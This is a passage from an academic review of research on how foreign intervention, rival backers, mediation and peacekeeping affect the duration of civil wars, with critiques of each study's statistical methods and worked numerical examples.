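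According to Potter and Scott, Elbadawi and Sambanis worked in two steps. They first used a probit, a regression that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, to model whether a foreign state intervenes. Intervention was more likely when casualties were high or the war was already in progress in the previous period, and less likely in ethnic conflicts than in others. They then used an ordered probit, which works with ranked categories, to relate the length of the war to the probability from the first step. Wars with a higher predicted chance of intervention lasted longer, and Elbadawi and Sambanis noted that earlier studies had not found this.

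The two-step model replaces actual intervention with its predicted probability. Suppose two wars have the same casualties, ethnic make-up and history of fighting, but only one has a foreign backer. In a model of actual intervention, the difference in their lengths counts as an effect of the backer. In the two-step model, both wars have the same predicted chance of intervention, say 0.6, so that difference no longer counts as an effect of support. This removes some of the distortion, because the foreign state may have joined the war it backed for a reason that also made the war long, such as a rebel base in a remote region that the data don't record.

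The method works only if something in the first step affects the length of a war purely by making intervention more or less likely. The predictors that Potter and Scott list do not seem to meet this condition. A war with heavy casualties may be long because the two sides are evenly matched, and a war in progress in the last period has by definition not ended quickly. If heavy casualties lead to long wars for any reason other than foreign help, the predicted probability of intervention will partly reflect that effect, and the estimated effect of intervention will wrongly include it. Potter and Scott think Elbadawi and Sambanis dealt with the problem effectively, but that seems too generous given these predictors.

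The abstract of the working paper also separates biased interventions, which favor one side, from multilateral peace operations, which usually arrive at the end of a war or after both sides have agreed to a ceasefire. Peace operations that arrive when a war is almost over will look as if they shorten it. Biased interventions tend to come while a war is well under way, which can make them look as if they lengthen it. A study that combines the two mixes these opposite errors and could find that intervention either lengthens or shortens wars.

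*Expectations, rivalries, and civil war duration* (*International Interactions*, 2005) also used predicted probabilities, but as a measure of what the people fighting expected. It estimated how likely a state's foreign rivals were to intervene in its civil war. Higher expectations of rival intervention prolonged wars substantially, especially in transparent societies. A predicted probability of intervention can therefore represent either support that arrives or support that the parties hope for or fear, and a regression on war length does not distinguish between the two.

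### Support for rebels that shortens wars

Studies disagree most sharply over help to rebels. Elbadawi and Sambanis concluded that it lengthens wars. Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2004), in *On the Duration of Civil War*, used hazard regressions on large-scale conflicts between 1960 and 2000 and concluded that external military intervention on the rebels' side shortens wars. According to Linebarger and Enterline's chapter, the 2004 study found no effect of intervention on the government's side.

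They also found that low income, high inequality and moderate ethnic division lengthen wars, while a fall in the price of a country's commodity exports shortens them. They read the results as evidence against the view that rebellion is an investment that pays off after victory. The results were consistent with the view that rebellion is a business that makes money during the war, and with the view that it is a mistake that each side prolongs through overconfidence.

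Both findings on rebels could be true, but for different amounts of help. In Fearon and Laitin's model, moderate help to rebels lengthens a war and overwhelming help shortens it. An outside army marching on the capital is closer to overwhelming help, while a few crates of rifles each month are closer to moderate help. The 2004 result concerns military intervention, while Regan's count of 378 interventions for rebels includes economic help. According to the chapter in Mason and Mitchell, political scientist Stephen Gent argued in 2008 that outside states back only rebels with a credible chance of winning. If he is right, wars in which rebels received help might have ended sooner than others even without it.

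The baseline model in the 2001 draft used only 52 wars, which lasted from one month to over 30 years. It estimated sixteen coefficients besides the intercept, after the economists had dropped insignificant variables and tried others in turn. The draft's main tables contain no variable for intervention. Only a small share of the 52 wars can have had foreign troops on the rebels' side, so a few quick rebel victories could produce a strong effect. The 2004 article covers a somewhat longer period, but probably not many more wars.

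In their 2001 draft, Collier and colleagues found that inequality before a war had no significant effect on how long it lasted, but in the 2004 article they listed high inequality among the main characteristics that lengthen wars. In the draft, they also added a measure of emigrant communities that was available for fewer countries, and none of the variables that were significant in the baseline model remained so. This is normal with small samples, but it means that the finding on rebels needs support from other lists of wars.

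| Study | What it measures | Finding on the length of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Regan | Military, economic and neutral interventions, by month | Intervention lengthens wars; military help to one side has no significant effect |
| Balch-Lindsay and Enterline | Support for the government, the rebels or both | Support for both lengthens wars; support for the government brings settlement sooner |
| Elbadawi and Sambanis | Predicted chance of intervention | Intervention lengthens wars |
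| Collier and colleagues | Military intervention on each side | Help to rebels shortens wars; help to governments has no effect |

### Why the studies disagree

Patrick Regan, in later work cited by the chapter in Mason and Mitchell, suggested that many of the contradictions come from data sets with different definitions of civil war and of intervention. The lists of wars differ a lot. Balch-Lindsay and Enterline's begins in 1820, Regan's has 150 conflicts since 1945, and the baseline list in the Collier draft has 52 wars since 1960. Yet the wars on Regan's list and on the Collier list lasted about the same time on average, a little over seven years, so the difference in findings must come from which wars had support or from what else the models took into account.

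Decisions about where one war stops and another starts can hide the effect of support. In the Collier data, a country with several rebellions counts as being at war until the last of them ends. Ethiopia had up to six civil wars at the same time in the 1980s. If foreign troops had helped to end one of them, the data would show no change while the others continued. Collier and colleagues mention this way of counting as a possible reason why larger countries seem to have longer wars. It would also make the effect of support look weaker in those countries than it was.

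The choice of control variables can also hide or create an effect. In the Collier draft, a civil war in a neighbouring country cuts the chance of peace by 47 percent and makes a war 41 percent longer. Part of that effect may come from foreign support. The draft mentions governments that fight each other through rebels, such as Sudan supporting the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda and Uganda supporting the Sudan People's Liberation Army, but says the data cannot separate this from cases in which one rebel group operates on both sides of a border. A model that includes both neighbouring wars and foreign support will divide the effect between them, and a study that leaves out neighbouring wars may attribute all of it to foreign support.

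The decade a war began matters even more. By the draft's estimate, a war that started before 1980 was about eight times as likely to end in a given month as one that started later, though the confidence interval is wide. A study that left out the decade would overstate how much foreign support lengthens wars if support became more common over time, and understate it if support became less common.

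Scholars have also counted different things as intervention. Regan's list includes military and economic interventions and counts each separately, so one large invasion is one entry and ten small shipments are ten. Linebarger and Enterline suggest that sending troops may make both a quick victory and a settlement less likely, while less visible help has a stronger effect. That does not fit well with the Collier result for rebels. The Uppsala data on external support separate troops from weapons and money, so researchers can now check Linebarger and Enterline's claim.

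### Effects that change as a war goes on

A standard hazard model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that outside support multiplies the chance of a war ending by the same factor in its third month as in its two-hundredth. There are good reasons to doubt this. A shipment of anti-tank weapons might prolong a war in its first year by saving a rebel group from defeat, but end it in its fifth by bringing the group to power.

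Suppose wars without outside support have a 2 percent chance of ending each month, while wars with support have a 1 percent chance for the first 24 months and a 4 percent chance after that. At the end of the second year, 79 percent of the wars with support are still going on, compared with 62 percent of the others. By the fourth year, a smaller share of the wars with support is left, and on average they last 41 months, compared with 50 for the rest. A model with a single hazard ratio would reduce this changing effect to one number, which could indicate that support lengthens wars, shortens them or does nothing, depending on how many wars ended early. Comparing the shares of wars still going on at a single point in time has the same weakness.

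In the Collier draft, the chance of peace follows a U shape over the life of a war. Many wars end in the first two years, the chance is lowest in the third and fourth, and by the sixth it is back to about its starting level. The model allows for this by giving each phase of a war its own baseline chance of peace, but it still assumes that outside support changes that baseline by the same ratio in every phase.

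Researchers test whether a ratio changes by letting the variable have a different effect in each phase of the war. Collier and colleagues did this for each variable that had been significant, and found a clear change only for schooling. Wars were shorter in countries where more boys attended secondary school, but this link weakened as the fighting went on. They suggest that educated people are the most likely to leave the country during a long war. Their main models have no variable for intervention, so they could not test whether the effect of foreign support changes over time.

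Other studies suggest that the effect of intervention changes as a war goes on. According to the chapter in Mason and Mitchell, David Mason and colleagues found in 1999 that intervention on either side made a settlement less likely, but that this effect weakened in longer wars. The same chapter cites several studies suggesting that the odds of a military victory fall to nearly zero after about five years. If support acts mostly by making a victory possible or preventing one, it should have most of its effect in those first years. After that, it may affect little except whether the two sides negotiate.

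The effect of support can also appear to weaken over time when it hasn't changed. Suppose half of all wars are easy to end, with a 5 percent chance of ending each month, and half are hard to end, with a 1 percent chance. Foreign support always halves both chances. At first, a model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds will estimate an average chance of 3 percent without support and 1.5 percent with it, a ratio of 0.5. By month 48, most of the easy wars without support have ended, and the average among the unsupported wars still going on has fallen to about 1.5 percent. More of the easy wars with support have survived, so the average among supported wars is about 1.05 percent. The ratio has risen to 0.7, although support still halves each war's chance of ending.

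Collier and colleagues tried to correct for hidden differences of this kind with a model that assigned each country to one of two unobserved types. Without the correction, a war in the last phase was slightly less likely to end in a given month than a new one, but with it, such a war was more than five times as likely to end. An estimate that changes this much with one technical choice, and is based on 52 wars, can't reliably show how the chance of peace changes after the first few years. Testing whether support has a different effect early and late is harder still, because it means dividing the same few wars again, by phase and by whether they had a backer.

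## Wars in which both sides have foreign backers

Studies that separate support for both sides from support for one side usually find that wars last longer when both sides have foreign support, and Regan's argument about opposing interventions is consistent with this. There are exceptions. For example, the 1997 war in Congo-Brazzaville ended within months although both sides had foreign backers, while a war of the same type in Angola lasted sixteen years. Political scientists have tried to explain how rival backers prolong wars and to measure which kinds of rivalry prolong them most.

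### Enough help to avoid defeat

Noel Anderson developed his explanation in a doctoral thesis, then in the article *Competitive Intervention, Protracted Conflict, and the Global Prevalence of Civil War* (2019) and the book *Wars Without End* (2025). He starts from two familiar effects of aid to both sides. It lowers the cost of fighting, which narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, and it makes battles less informative about the likely outcome of the war, because a side that loses a town can expect its backer to replace the lost equipment.

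Generous aid of any kind could have these effects, but Anderson adds a reason why the aid rarely becomes large enough to win. Each backer wants its side to win, but a decisive push could draw it into direct fighting with the rival backer, so it sends enough to prevent defeat while withholding aid that might bring victory.

Suppose a backer values its side's victory at 10, a stalemate at 0, defeat at −10, and a direct clash with the rival backer at −100. Modest aid cuts its side's chance of defeat this year from 20 percent to 3 percent, an expected gain of 1.7, with no risk of a clash. Decisive aid would also give its side a 25 percent chance of victory, worth another 2.5, but it would add a 5 percent chance of a clash, an expected loss of 5. The backer therefore sends modest aid. If the rival backer makes the same calculation, each side has a 3 percent chance of defeat each year, and the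 war lasts about 17 years on average.

Anderson finds this caution in tactical decisions in Angola and Afghanistan about where foreign troops could move, when they could open fire and which targets they could attack.

In a review of *Wars Without End*, the political scientist Bethany Lacina (2025) thinks these cases are too narrow for the theory. She points out that in both of them, and in a shorter study of Syria, the danger of escalation came from tension between Washington and Moscow. Two neighbouring states without nuclear weapons have less to fear from each other. If the backer in the example stood to lose 20 from a clash instead of 100, its expected loss would be only 1, and it would send decisive aid. Lacina would therefore treat the danger as a variable and use it to predict how backers behave and how long a war lasts. That would be a sharper test than comparing wars that have backers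 on both sides to all other wars.

### Backers without a rival

Anderson finds that civil wars with foreign backers on both sides lasted longer than others, both during the Cold War and after it. His statistical tests cover all civil wars fought between 1975 and 2009, and his descriptive data go back to 1946. He counts every kind of military help, not only troops, and by that measure about three-quarters of the civil conflicts between 1946 and 2009 had foreign support.

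Anderson's results for one-sided support are harder to reconcile with the theory. If backers limit aid because they fear a rival, a backer without a rival should be free to help its side win, and wars with one-sided support should be the shortest. As Lacina notes, Anderson instead estimates that wars without foreign support end earliest, although the difference between these and wars with one-sided support is not statistically significant.

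Han and Keskin found much the same using different data for 1975 to 2017. In their main model, a conflict with one-sided support was about 14 percent less likely to end in a given year than one without support, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 32 percent less likely to 9 percent more likely. One-sided support therefore probably does not shorten wars much on average.

Both studies put support for governments and support for rebels in the same category. Earlier work suggests that the two have different effects, so an average across them may be misleading. Backers may also limit their support for reasons unrelated to a rival backer, such as cost. The result therefore does not refute Anderson's account of two-sided wars, but it suggests that removing the rival would not be enough to produce a quick victory.

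Foreign states may also be drawn to wars that would have been long without them. Anderson checked whether they simply join wars that have already lasted a long time, but Lacina objects that some wars may be hard to end from the start, for reasons that also attract backers in the first months. She doubts that any statistical model can fully remove this problem, and she faults the book's case studies for not addressing whether the wars would have been long anyway.

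### Shorter wars after the Cold War

About 40 percent of civil wars during the Cold War had foreign backers on both sides, including 11 percent in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave military aid to opposing sides at the same time. After 1990, the share with backers on both sides was about 20 percent. Anderson argues that this decline helped make civil wars shorter on average and less common worldwide, according to the Conflict Research Society (2026), which gave his *Wars Without End* its annual book prize.

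The effect of the decline in two-sided support depends on how much longer two-sided wars last than others. Suppose they last 15 years on average and other wars last 7. If the share of wars that are two-sided falls from 40 to 20 percent, the overall average falls from 10.2 years to 8.6, or by about a sixth. If wars start at a steady rate, the number in progress eventually falls by the same proportion. For the same change in share to shorten the average war by a third, two-sided wars would have to last six times as long as others. The decline in two-sided support could therefore explain part of a large drop in the number of wars in progress, but probably not most of it.

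Han and Keskin also estimate that, with the number of opposing backers held equal, a conflict during the Cold War was about 56 percent less likely to end in a given year than one outside it. Rival backing may still explain some of that gap, because a count of states does not measure how much each one gave, and the superpowers gave a great deal. Other differences between the periods could account for the rest.

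The number of conflicts has since risen to a record. If Anderson is right, rival backers should have become more common again, but his data end in 2009 and the Uppsala data on external support end in 2017, so neither can show whether this has happened.

### Backers that can block a deal

Some foreign backers pursue aims of their own, such as control of a border strip, instead of victory for their side or a settlement. Cunningham argues in *Blocking Resolution* (2010) that a state like this makes a war harder to end for two reasons. It is another party that must approve any settlement, and it has less reason to negotiate than the people fighting because it suffers less from the war and gains less from peace.

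In the earlier bargaining example, the government and the rebels both prefer any deal that gives the rebels between 0.12 and 0.28 of the stake. Suppose a neighbouring state arms the rebels to tie down the government's army. Continued war is worth 0.04 to this neighbour after its costs. A settlement is worth a tenth of the rebels' share to it, because the rebels would give it some influence in the new government. Even the best deal the rebels could get, 0.28, is worth only 0.028 to the neighbour, so it prefers the war. If it can stop the rebels from signing, perhaps by threatening to arm a faction that rejects the deal, no division of power between the government and the rebels will end the fighting.

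But peace would save the government and the rebels 0.16 between them. If the rebels got 0.2, the neighbour would need only another 0.02 to do as well as it does from war. The government might be able to provide that by closing camps on its own territory used by rebels who attack the neighbour. A backer with its own aims therefore makes a settlement impossible only if the talks leave those aims out, or if nobody can meet them or credibly promise to.

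Cunningham collected data on the goals of all interventions in civil wars since the Second World War and analyzed them with Cox regressions, which estimate how different factors affect the chance of a war ending at a given time. Interventions with an independent agenda made wars substantially longer, and their effect was much larger than that of interventions in general. He suggests that these interventions account for the established finding that intervention prolongs wars.

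If he is right, much of the confusion over one-sided support could come from mixing backers that want a quick victory with backers that benefit from delay. But backers' goals are hard to measure. Governments rarely announce that they want a neighbour's war to continue, so researchers have to infer their aims from what they did. A researcher who concludes that a state never wanted the war to end because it supplied rebels year after year is using the war's length as part of the evidence for the goal that is supposed to explain it.

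Whether foreign backers support opposing sides or the same side may also matter. In *Networks of third-party interveners and civil war duration*, Aydin and Regan (2012) distinguished interveners that balance, by joining the side opposite an existing backer, from those that bandwagon, by joining a side that already has one. According to Han and Keskin's summary, Aydin and Regan found that balancing signals a long-term commitment by foreign patrons. Each side then has less reason to make concessions and can play the rival sponsors against each other to get more aid.

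Aydin and Regan coded each intervention, month by month, as balancing or not. If both were balancing, a state joining a war that already had several foreign backers would therefore be coded the same way as the first state to oppose a lone backer.

### Counting pairs of opposing backers

Han and Keskin try to measure rivalry in each war by counting the pairs of states that support opposite sides in the same year, which they call competitive intervener dyads. If three states back the government and two back the rebels, there are six pairs. They argue that each backer judges for itself how strong and trustworthy its opponents are, so more pairs mean more separate judgements to reconcile before a side can agree to stop fighting.

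The number of opposing pairs depends on which side a new backer joins. If three states support the government and one supports the rebels, there are three pairs. A new backer for the government raises the count to four, while a new backer for the rebels raises it to six. This lets Han and Keskin partly separate the effect of opposition from the effect of having many foreign states in a war. The separation is only partial because the number of pairs tends to rise with the number of states.

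Han and Keskin combined UCDP's external support data with its list of conflicts, using only support that the coders considered substantiated. The data cover 1,677 conflict-years from 1975 to 2017. Both sides had support in 540 of these conflict-years, and only one side had it in 721. Han and Keskin record support in every year it was given, rather than only in the month it began.

The main Cox model covers 323 conflict episodes. Each additional pair of opposing foreign backers lowers a war's hazard of ending by about 10 percent. A war with three pairs, the median for years with two-sided support, would have a hazard about 28 percent lower than one without foreign support. If 20 percent of unsupported wars end each year, about 14 percent of wars with three pairs would, and their average length would be seven years instead of five.

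Each pair of interstate rivals is estimated to lower the hazard by about 29 percent, compared with about 10 percent for each pair of non-rivals. Distrust between rivals should make each doubt that the other will stop sending arms after a deal. Han and Keskin count two states as rivals if they see each other as enemies and clash often, or if they have unresolved disputes, mutual distrust and occasional confrontations. The estimates come from a model that covers 298 episodes and uses rivalry data that stop in 2015.

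| Model | Each pair | Each pair of rivals | Each other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Cox model | −10% | −29% | −10% |
| Also controls for the number of backers | −8% | −27% | −9% |
| Also controls for the number of backers and for US–Russian opposition | −8% | −31% | −10% |
| Only conflicts shorter than ten years | −10% | −28% | −9% |
| Exponential model (constant baseline hazard) | −15% | −40% | −9% |

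The table gives the change in the hazard implied by each model's coefficients. The estimates are fairly steady, and they do not depend on American–Russian confrontation, which accounts for only about a tenth of the conflict-years with two-sided support. One check adds less than it appears to, because allowing each country its own tendency towards long wars seems to have changed nothing. That model produced the same coefficients as the ordinary model for all pairs together, and the same measure of fit to two decimal places.

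The gap between rivals and other pairs of opposing backers is less certain than Han and Keskin suggest. In the main model, the coefficients are −0.34 for rivals and −0.11 for other pairs, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.05. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the difference is about 1.5 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap is clearer in the models that assume a particular shape for the baseline hazard. Rivals plausibly prolong wars more than other opposing backers do, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that opposing backers in general are associated with longer wars.

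### Two hundred pairs in Afghanistan

Multiplying the number of backers on each side gives implausible results when one coalition is large. In 2014, the Afghan government had support from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and 46 other countries, and the Taliban had support from Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which makes 50 × 4 = 200 pairs. If each pair reduced the hazard of the war ending by 10 percent, the hazard would fall by a factor of more than a billion and the war would practically never end, but it ended in 2021.

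The estimate therefore cannot apply to wars with very many pairs, although it may be reasonable for the nearly three-quarters of two-sided conflict-years that had fewer than five. The measure also weights every pair equally, so a small NATO member with a few dozen trainers in Kabul, paired with Qatar, counts as much as the United States paired with Russia. Most of the 50 governments followed an American-led strategy and probably did not make independent judgements about the Taliban.

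Han and Keskin could have tested how much this matters by counting a coalition under joint command as one backer, or by using a measure that grows more slowly as backers are added. In their published checks, they change the statistical model, the controls and the sample, but not how they count pairs.

The working paper's introduction and results section give different figures for the effect. The introduction gives 7 percentage points for each pair, 31 for a pair of rivals and 8 for any other pair, while the results section gives 10.5, 29 and 10.5 percent. The 31 matches the model with all the extra controls, so the introduction may draw on different models. "Percentage points" is also the wrong unit, because the figures are relative changes in the hazard. A 10 percent cut to a hazard of 20 percent leaves 18 percent, while a cut of 10 percentage points would leave 10 percent.

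Han and Keskin also report an average of 2.824 pairs for the 540 conflict-years with two-sided support, but 4,087 pairs divided by 540 is about 7.6. They say that four pairs of rivals reduce the hazard to 0.36 of its baseline and that two other pairs reduce it to 0.72, but their coefficients give those values for three pairs of each kind. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the main result, but the coefficients are a better guide to its size than the text.

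The UCDP data count a conflict as over once it fails to meet the criteria, which include a minimum number of deaths, for a full year. Weapons from outside could keep deaths above that minimum in a war that would otherwise have faded without a settlement or a victory. Some of the estimated effect may therefore come from low-level rebellions staying in the data, which would be little evidence that rival backers prevent peace agreements.

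### Wars that last longer than expected

In *Civil Wars Worldwide, 1944-2006*, a draft chapter of the book *Quagmire in Civil War*, Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl asks whether foreign interest in a country before a civil war makes a quagmire more likely. A quagmire here is a war that lasts much longer than its circumstances would lead one to expect. He avoided measuring support during the war because the course of the fighting affects who gets it.

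In the chapter's theory, foreign aid is a subsidy that helps a side stay in the war. Taking and holding territory costs much more than raids and bombardment, especially in rough terrain or among a hostile population. A side with enough aid to keep going may therefore settle for raids and bombardment, which are cheaper but cannot win the war. This should happen only where foreign powers care enough about the country to pay for the aid.

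Schulhofer-Wohl used pre-war conditions such as terrain, income, army size and earlier civil wars to predict how long each of 140 wars would last. The 30 wars that outlasted their predictions by a wide enough margin were classed as quagmires. They include wars that were not among the longest, such as the Nagorno-Karabakh war of 1991 to 1994.

The cut-off was the 15th percentile of the distribution that the prediction errors should follow. If that distribution is right, ordinary variation would put about 21 of the 140 wars beyond the cut-off even if quagmires were not a distinct type. Some of the 30 are probably wars at the long end of the normal range.

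Oil and gas exporters were 14.3 percentage points more likely to have a quagmire, a large difference when only 21 percent of all the wars became one. Each one-unit increase in imports from NATO countries, measured on a logarithmic scale, raised the probability by 3.2 points, but this effect was significant only at the 10 percent level. Being close to a great power had no significant effect.

These results fit the idea that foreign interests prolong wars, but they don't show that foreign aid was the cause. Oil can also prolong a war without foreign backers, because it can fund an army or a rebellion and makes control of the state more valuable. Measuring foreign interests instead of actual support avoids one source of bias, since a war cannot change how much oil a country exported before it began. But it doesn't separate the effect of foreign aid from these other effects of oil.

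Some of the findings on domestic conditions also go against the theory. Under the theory, stronger limits on the executive should make quagmires less likely. They do in countries that are not major oil and gas exporters, but in major exporters they make quagmires more likely. Schulhofer-Wohl suggests that the effect of oil may outweigh the effect of these limits.

### Why backers don't leave

Fear of a wider war may explain why backers do not send more support, but not why they stay. Linebarger and Enterline (2023), in *Forever wars*, looked for an explanation in the backers' domestic politics. When the opposition controls the legislature, it can use a withdrawal as evidence that the leader is incompetent. Voters may know little about the war, but they care whether their leader seems competent, so the leader has a reason to keep intervening even if the war looks unwinnable.

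Linebarger and Enterline studied interventions in support of civil war governments between 1975 and 2009. They found that divided government, in which opposing parties control the executive and the legislature, made a backer less likely to end its support before the war was over. Their argument applies mainly to democracies, and their sample leaves out backers of rebels. These backers often work in secret and may be able to leave without a public defeat.

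The two opening examples fit the theory poorly. Donald Trump wanted to leave Afghanistan but sent about 4,000 more troops there in 2017, when his own party controlled both houses of Congress. Emmanuel Macron expanded the French deployment in the Sahel while his allies held a majority in the National Assembly. Both leaders stayed without the pressure that the theory describes, although two cases do not refute a statistical tendency. They may have feared being blamed for a collapse after withdrawal, whichever party controlled the legislature.

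Anderson describes the danger of a military clash with a rival power, which keeps leaders from sending enough aid to win. Fear of being blamed at home for withdrawing also keeps them from cutting aid so far that their side loses. Aid can stay between those limits for years, even if no one planned a long war. In Fearon and Laitin's model, such a war ends mainly when one side loses a backer, so a change of government in a foreign capital could matter as much as a change on the battlefield.

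## Neutral intervention by mediators and peacekeepers

Some outside states enter a civil war to stop the fighting rather than to help one side win. In mediation, an outsider helps the two sides negotiate but cannot impose a deal. In peacekeeping, outside troops and police monitor a ceasefire, protect civilians or stand between the two armies. Regan linked neutral interventions to longer wars and judged them less effective than those that favored one side, although mediation and peacekeeping should both shorten wars.

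### What Regan counted as neutral

In Regan's 2002 data, which covered military and economic involvement but not diplomacy, an intervention was neutral if the outsider gave such help to both sides. This has little in common with hosting peace talks. In the earlier bargaining example, an outsider that covered half of each side's war costs would shrink the bargaining range from 0.16 to 0.08, so even-handed help of this kind could well prolong a war.

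The estimate is weak because it is based on only 50 neutral interventions. If the data record only the month each intervention began, there is a 56 percent chance that no war would end in any of those months, even if neutral help had no effect.

Most of the period Regan studied also fell within the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could veto United Nations action. Gowan and Stedman (2018) describe how the vetoes constrained the UN's role in civil wars while patrons tried to keep their clients from losing. Neutral military missions from those decades may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

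### Mediation and effects that fade

Regan and Aydin (2006), in *Diplomacy and Other Forms of Intervention in Civil Wars*, asked why policymakers expect intervention to shorten wars when most researchers find the opposite. They blamed the way earlier models were specified, so they added mediation and let the effect of each intervention fade over time.

Suppose a round of talks doubles a war's chance of ending from 1 to 2 percent a month, and the extra chance halves every six months. The monthly chance is then 1.5 percent after half a year and 1.25 percent after a year. A model that counts the talks only in the month they take place leaves out about nine-tenths of the extra chance, while one that treats the effect as permanent implies that a failed conference in 1975 still made peace more likely in 1990.

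With both changes in place, Regan and Aydin found that mediation had a "dramatic effect" in shortening civil wars. Economic interventions could also shorten them once the model took diplomacy into account, but military help to one side still did not. According to Linebarger and Enterline's chapter in Mason and Mitchell, both the 2006 article and Regan's earlier one found that biased interventions had no effect.

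If a study leaves out mediation, economic help can appear to prolong wars when it actually shortens them. Suppose a war has a 2 percent chance of ending each month, mediation doubles that chance, and economic help raises it by a quarter. If mediators are at work in half of the months without economic help but only a tenth of the months with it, the average chance is 3 percent without economic help and 2.75 percent with it. Comparing only these averages would make economic help appear to prolong wars. This may have happened in the earlier studies, but only if states that sent money were less likely to mediate, or if others were less likely to mediate where money was sent.

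The mediation result is open to doubt because governments and rebels may accept a mediator when they are already close to a deal. Many wars would then end soon after talks begin, whatever the mediator does. A mediation effect that is strongest at the start and then fades would produce the same pattern, so the decay term does not show which explanation is correct.

Mediators and warring parties also make choices that bias comparisons between mediated and unmediated wars, in both directions. *Mediation, Military and Money* (Rohner 2022), a research review, cites evidence that states prefer to mediate where success looks achievable, partly for the prestige, as in Norway's case. That would make mediation look more effective than it is. The review also cites a finding that the parties tend to accept mediators only in the most intense wars, which could make mediation look less effective. It quotes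 other scholars who note that several of the conflicts left without mediation are jihadist or religious. Rohner concludes that researchers have had difficulty establishing a causal effect of mediation.

There are far more mediations to study than there were neutral interventions in Regan's first data. Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon, in their chapter of Mason and Mitchell, report that the dataset Regan, Aydin and Frank published in 2009 has 438 diplomatic interventions in 153 civil conflicts between 1945 and 1999. Of these interventions, 352 were mediations.

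### What a mediator can change

Kathman and Shannon describe mediation as voluntary and political. The parties decide whether to take part, and nothing legally binds them to reach an agreement or honour one. Governments often refuse to enter mediation because sitting down with rebels gives the rebels a degree of recognition. Some mediators only settle the agenda and timetable, while others work on the terms. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, mediated a 2005 agreement that gave a rebel movement in Ivory Coast a role in the government.

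In Rohner's version of the bargaining model, a deal fails when the two sides' estimates of the rebels' chances differ by more than the combined costs of war as a share of the stake. In the running example, those costs are 0.16. If the rebels put their chance of winning at 0.4 and the government puts it at 0.2, the rebels want at least 0.32 of the stake and the government will give at most 0.28. A mediator who narrows the gap between the estimates to 0.1 or less makes a deal possible.

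The mediator could also pay for a settlement. If it promised each side aid worth 0.05 for signing, the rebels would settle for 0.27 and the government would offer up to 0.33, even though they still disagreed about who was winning. The aid has to depend on peace, because the same money paid during the war would lower the cost of fighting and make a settlement harder to reach.

Rohner cites a formal result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay that a mediator working through information can affect the outcome of a crisis only if it has its own source of information about the two sides. A mediator that only passes messages between the sides adds nothing they could not have told each other, and each side has reason to exaggerate. A state with good intelligence on both armies might therefore do better than a respected figure with none.

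### Peacekeepers during and after the fighting

Better information does not remove the fear that the other side will attack after a deal. Suppose the government and the rebels are evenly matched, but whichever side launches a surprise attack wins with probability 0.65, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.08 of the stake by fighting. Each side can then expect 0.57 from attacking first, so each wants at least that share. The two shares add up to 1.14, so no division of the stake can satisfy both sides. If peacekeepers reduce the chance that a surprise attack succeeds to 0.55, each side wants only 0.47 and a deal is possible again.

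Peacekeepers might guarantee a settlement by watching arms depots, separating the armies or threatening to respond to violations. The protection has to last through disarmament, when the rebels are weakest. In Rwanda, the government and the Tutsi-led rebels signed the Arusha Accords in 1993. The UN withdrew most of its force after attackers targeted its peacekeepers, and the war resumed alongside the genocide of 1994. The Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict later concluded that as few as 5,000 peacekeepers could have prevented much of the killing, as Linebarger and Enterline recount. That conclusion is untested, but the case shows that a guarantee offers little protection if the guarantor withdraws when attacked.

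The statistical evidence on peacekeeping is more consistent than the evidence on biased support. *UN Peacekeeping Stance and Civil Conflict Duration* (Pan 2026), a master's thesis at Duke University, reviews much of it. Kathman and Benson (2019) found that conflicts with larger deployments were shorter. Beardsley and colleagues (2019) found that violence tended to fall as the number of peacekeepers rose, and fell most when mediators were also at work. Clayton and Dorussen (2022) found that mediation and peacekeeping reinforce each other in ending civil wars.

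One explanation for the combined effect is that mediation helps the parties reach a deal and peacekeeping helps them keep it. Peacekeepers can also supply the independent information that a mediator needs. In his review, Rohner similarly concludes that peacekeeping can play a key role if outsiders coordinate it with security guarantees, shared political and military power, and measures that build trust.

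Scholars disagree about whether a peacekeeping mission's size matters. Kathman and Benson's result suggests that it does, but according to Pan, Ruggeri and colleagues (2017) found that ending a civil war depends on a mission's presence rather than its capability. Pan also cites evidence that UN missions make a victory by either side less likely. Peacekeepers who blocked victories without bringing a settlement would lengthen a war, as rival backers do in Fearon and Laitin's model, so sending more troops is not a substitute for a political process.

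Elbadawi and Sambanis noted that many peace operations arrive only when a war is over or nearly over, so for these missions the better question is whether fighting resumes. Pan cites a 2021 review by Barbara Walter and colleagues to support the view that a sustained presence helps consolidate local peace, and Rohner gives Bosnia as a case where peacekeepers kept violence from recurring.

### When the Security Council takes sides

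Pan's thesis examines whether the UN helps to end wars sooner when it stays neutral. Pan measures neutrality by the language of Security Council resolutions. In 2005, for example, the Council deplored abuses by militias in eastern Congo, and in a 2004 resolution on Darfur it faulted the Sudanese government. Pan adds a point to a conflict's score each time the Council supports the government or condemns the rebels, and subtracts a point each time it supports the rebels or condemns the government. The scores run from −7 to +7, and zero counts as neutral.

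The data cover 210 civil conflicts between 1946 and 2015. The Council took an explicit position in only 52 of them. It leaned towards the state in 33 and towards the rebels in 6, and was neutral in 13. Pan used a Cox model to relate how far the Council leaned, in either direction, to the chance that a war would end.

Without control variables, the war was less likely to end when the lean towards one side was stronger, and less likely to end with a lean towards either side than with neutrality. With controls, the first result was only marginally significant and the separate results for each side were no longer significant. Pan calls the support for neutrality strong, which these estimates don't justify, but also says that the estimates are correlations and not evidence of cause.

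Even the correlation is hard to interpret. The 158 conflicts on which the Council took no position score zero, the same as those on which it was deliberately neutral. Pan adds a count of resolutions to separate silence from neutrality, but the Council was deliberately neutral in only 13 conflicts. A longer war also gives the Council more occasions to condemn someone, and measuring the resolutions a year before the outcome only partly removes that problem.

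The results for rebels are also mixed. When Pan entered the four kinds of statement separately, support for the government was associated with longer wars and support for the rebels with shorter ones. In a different check, wars in which the Council leaned towards the rebels were less likely to end than those in which it leaned towards the state. With six such conflicts, one or two unusual wars could produce either result.

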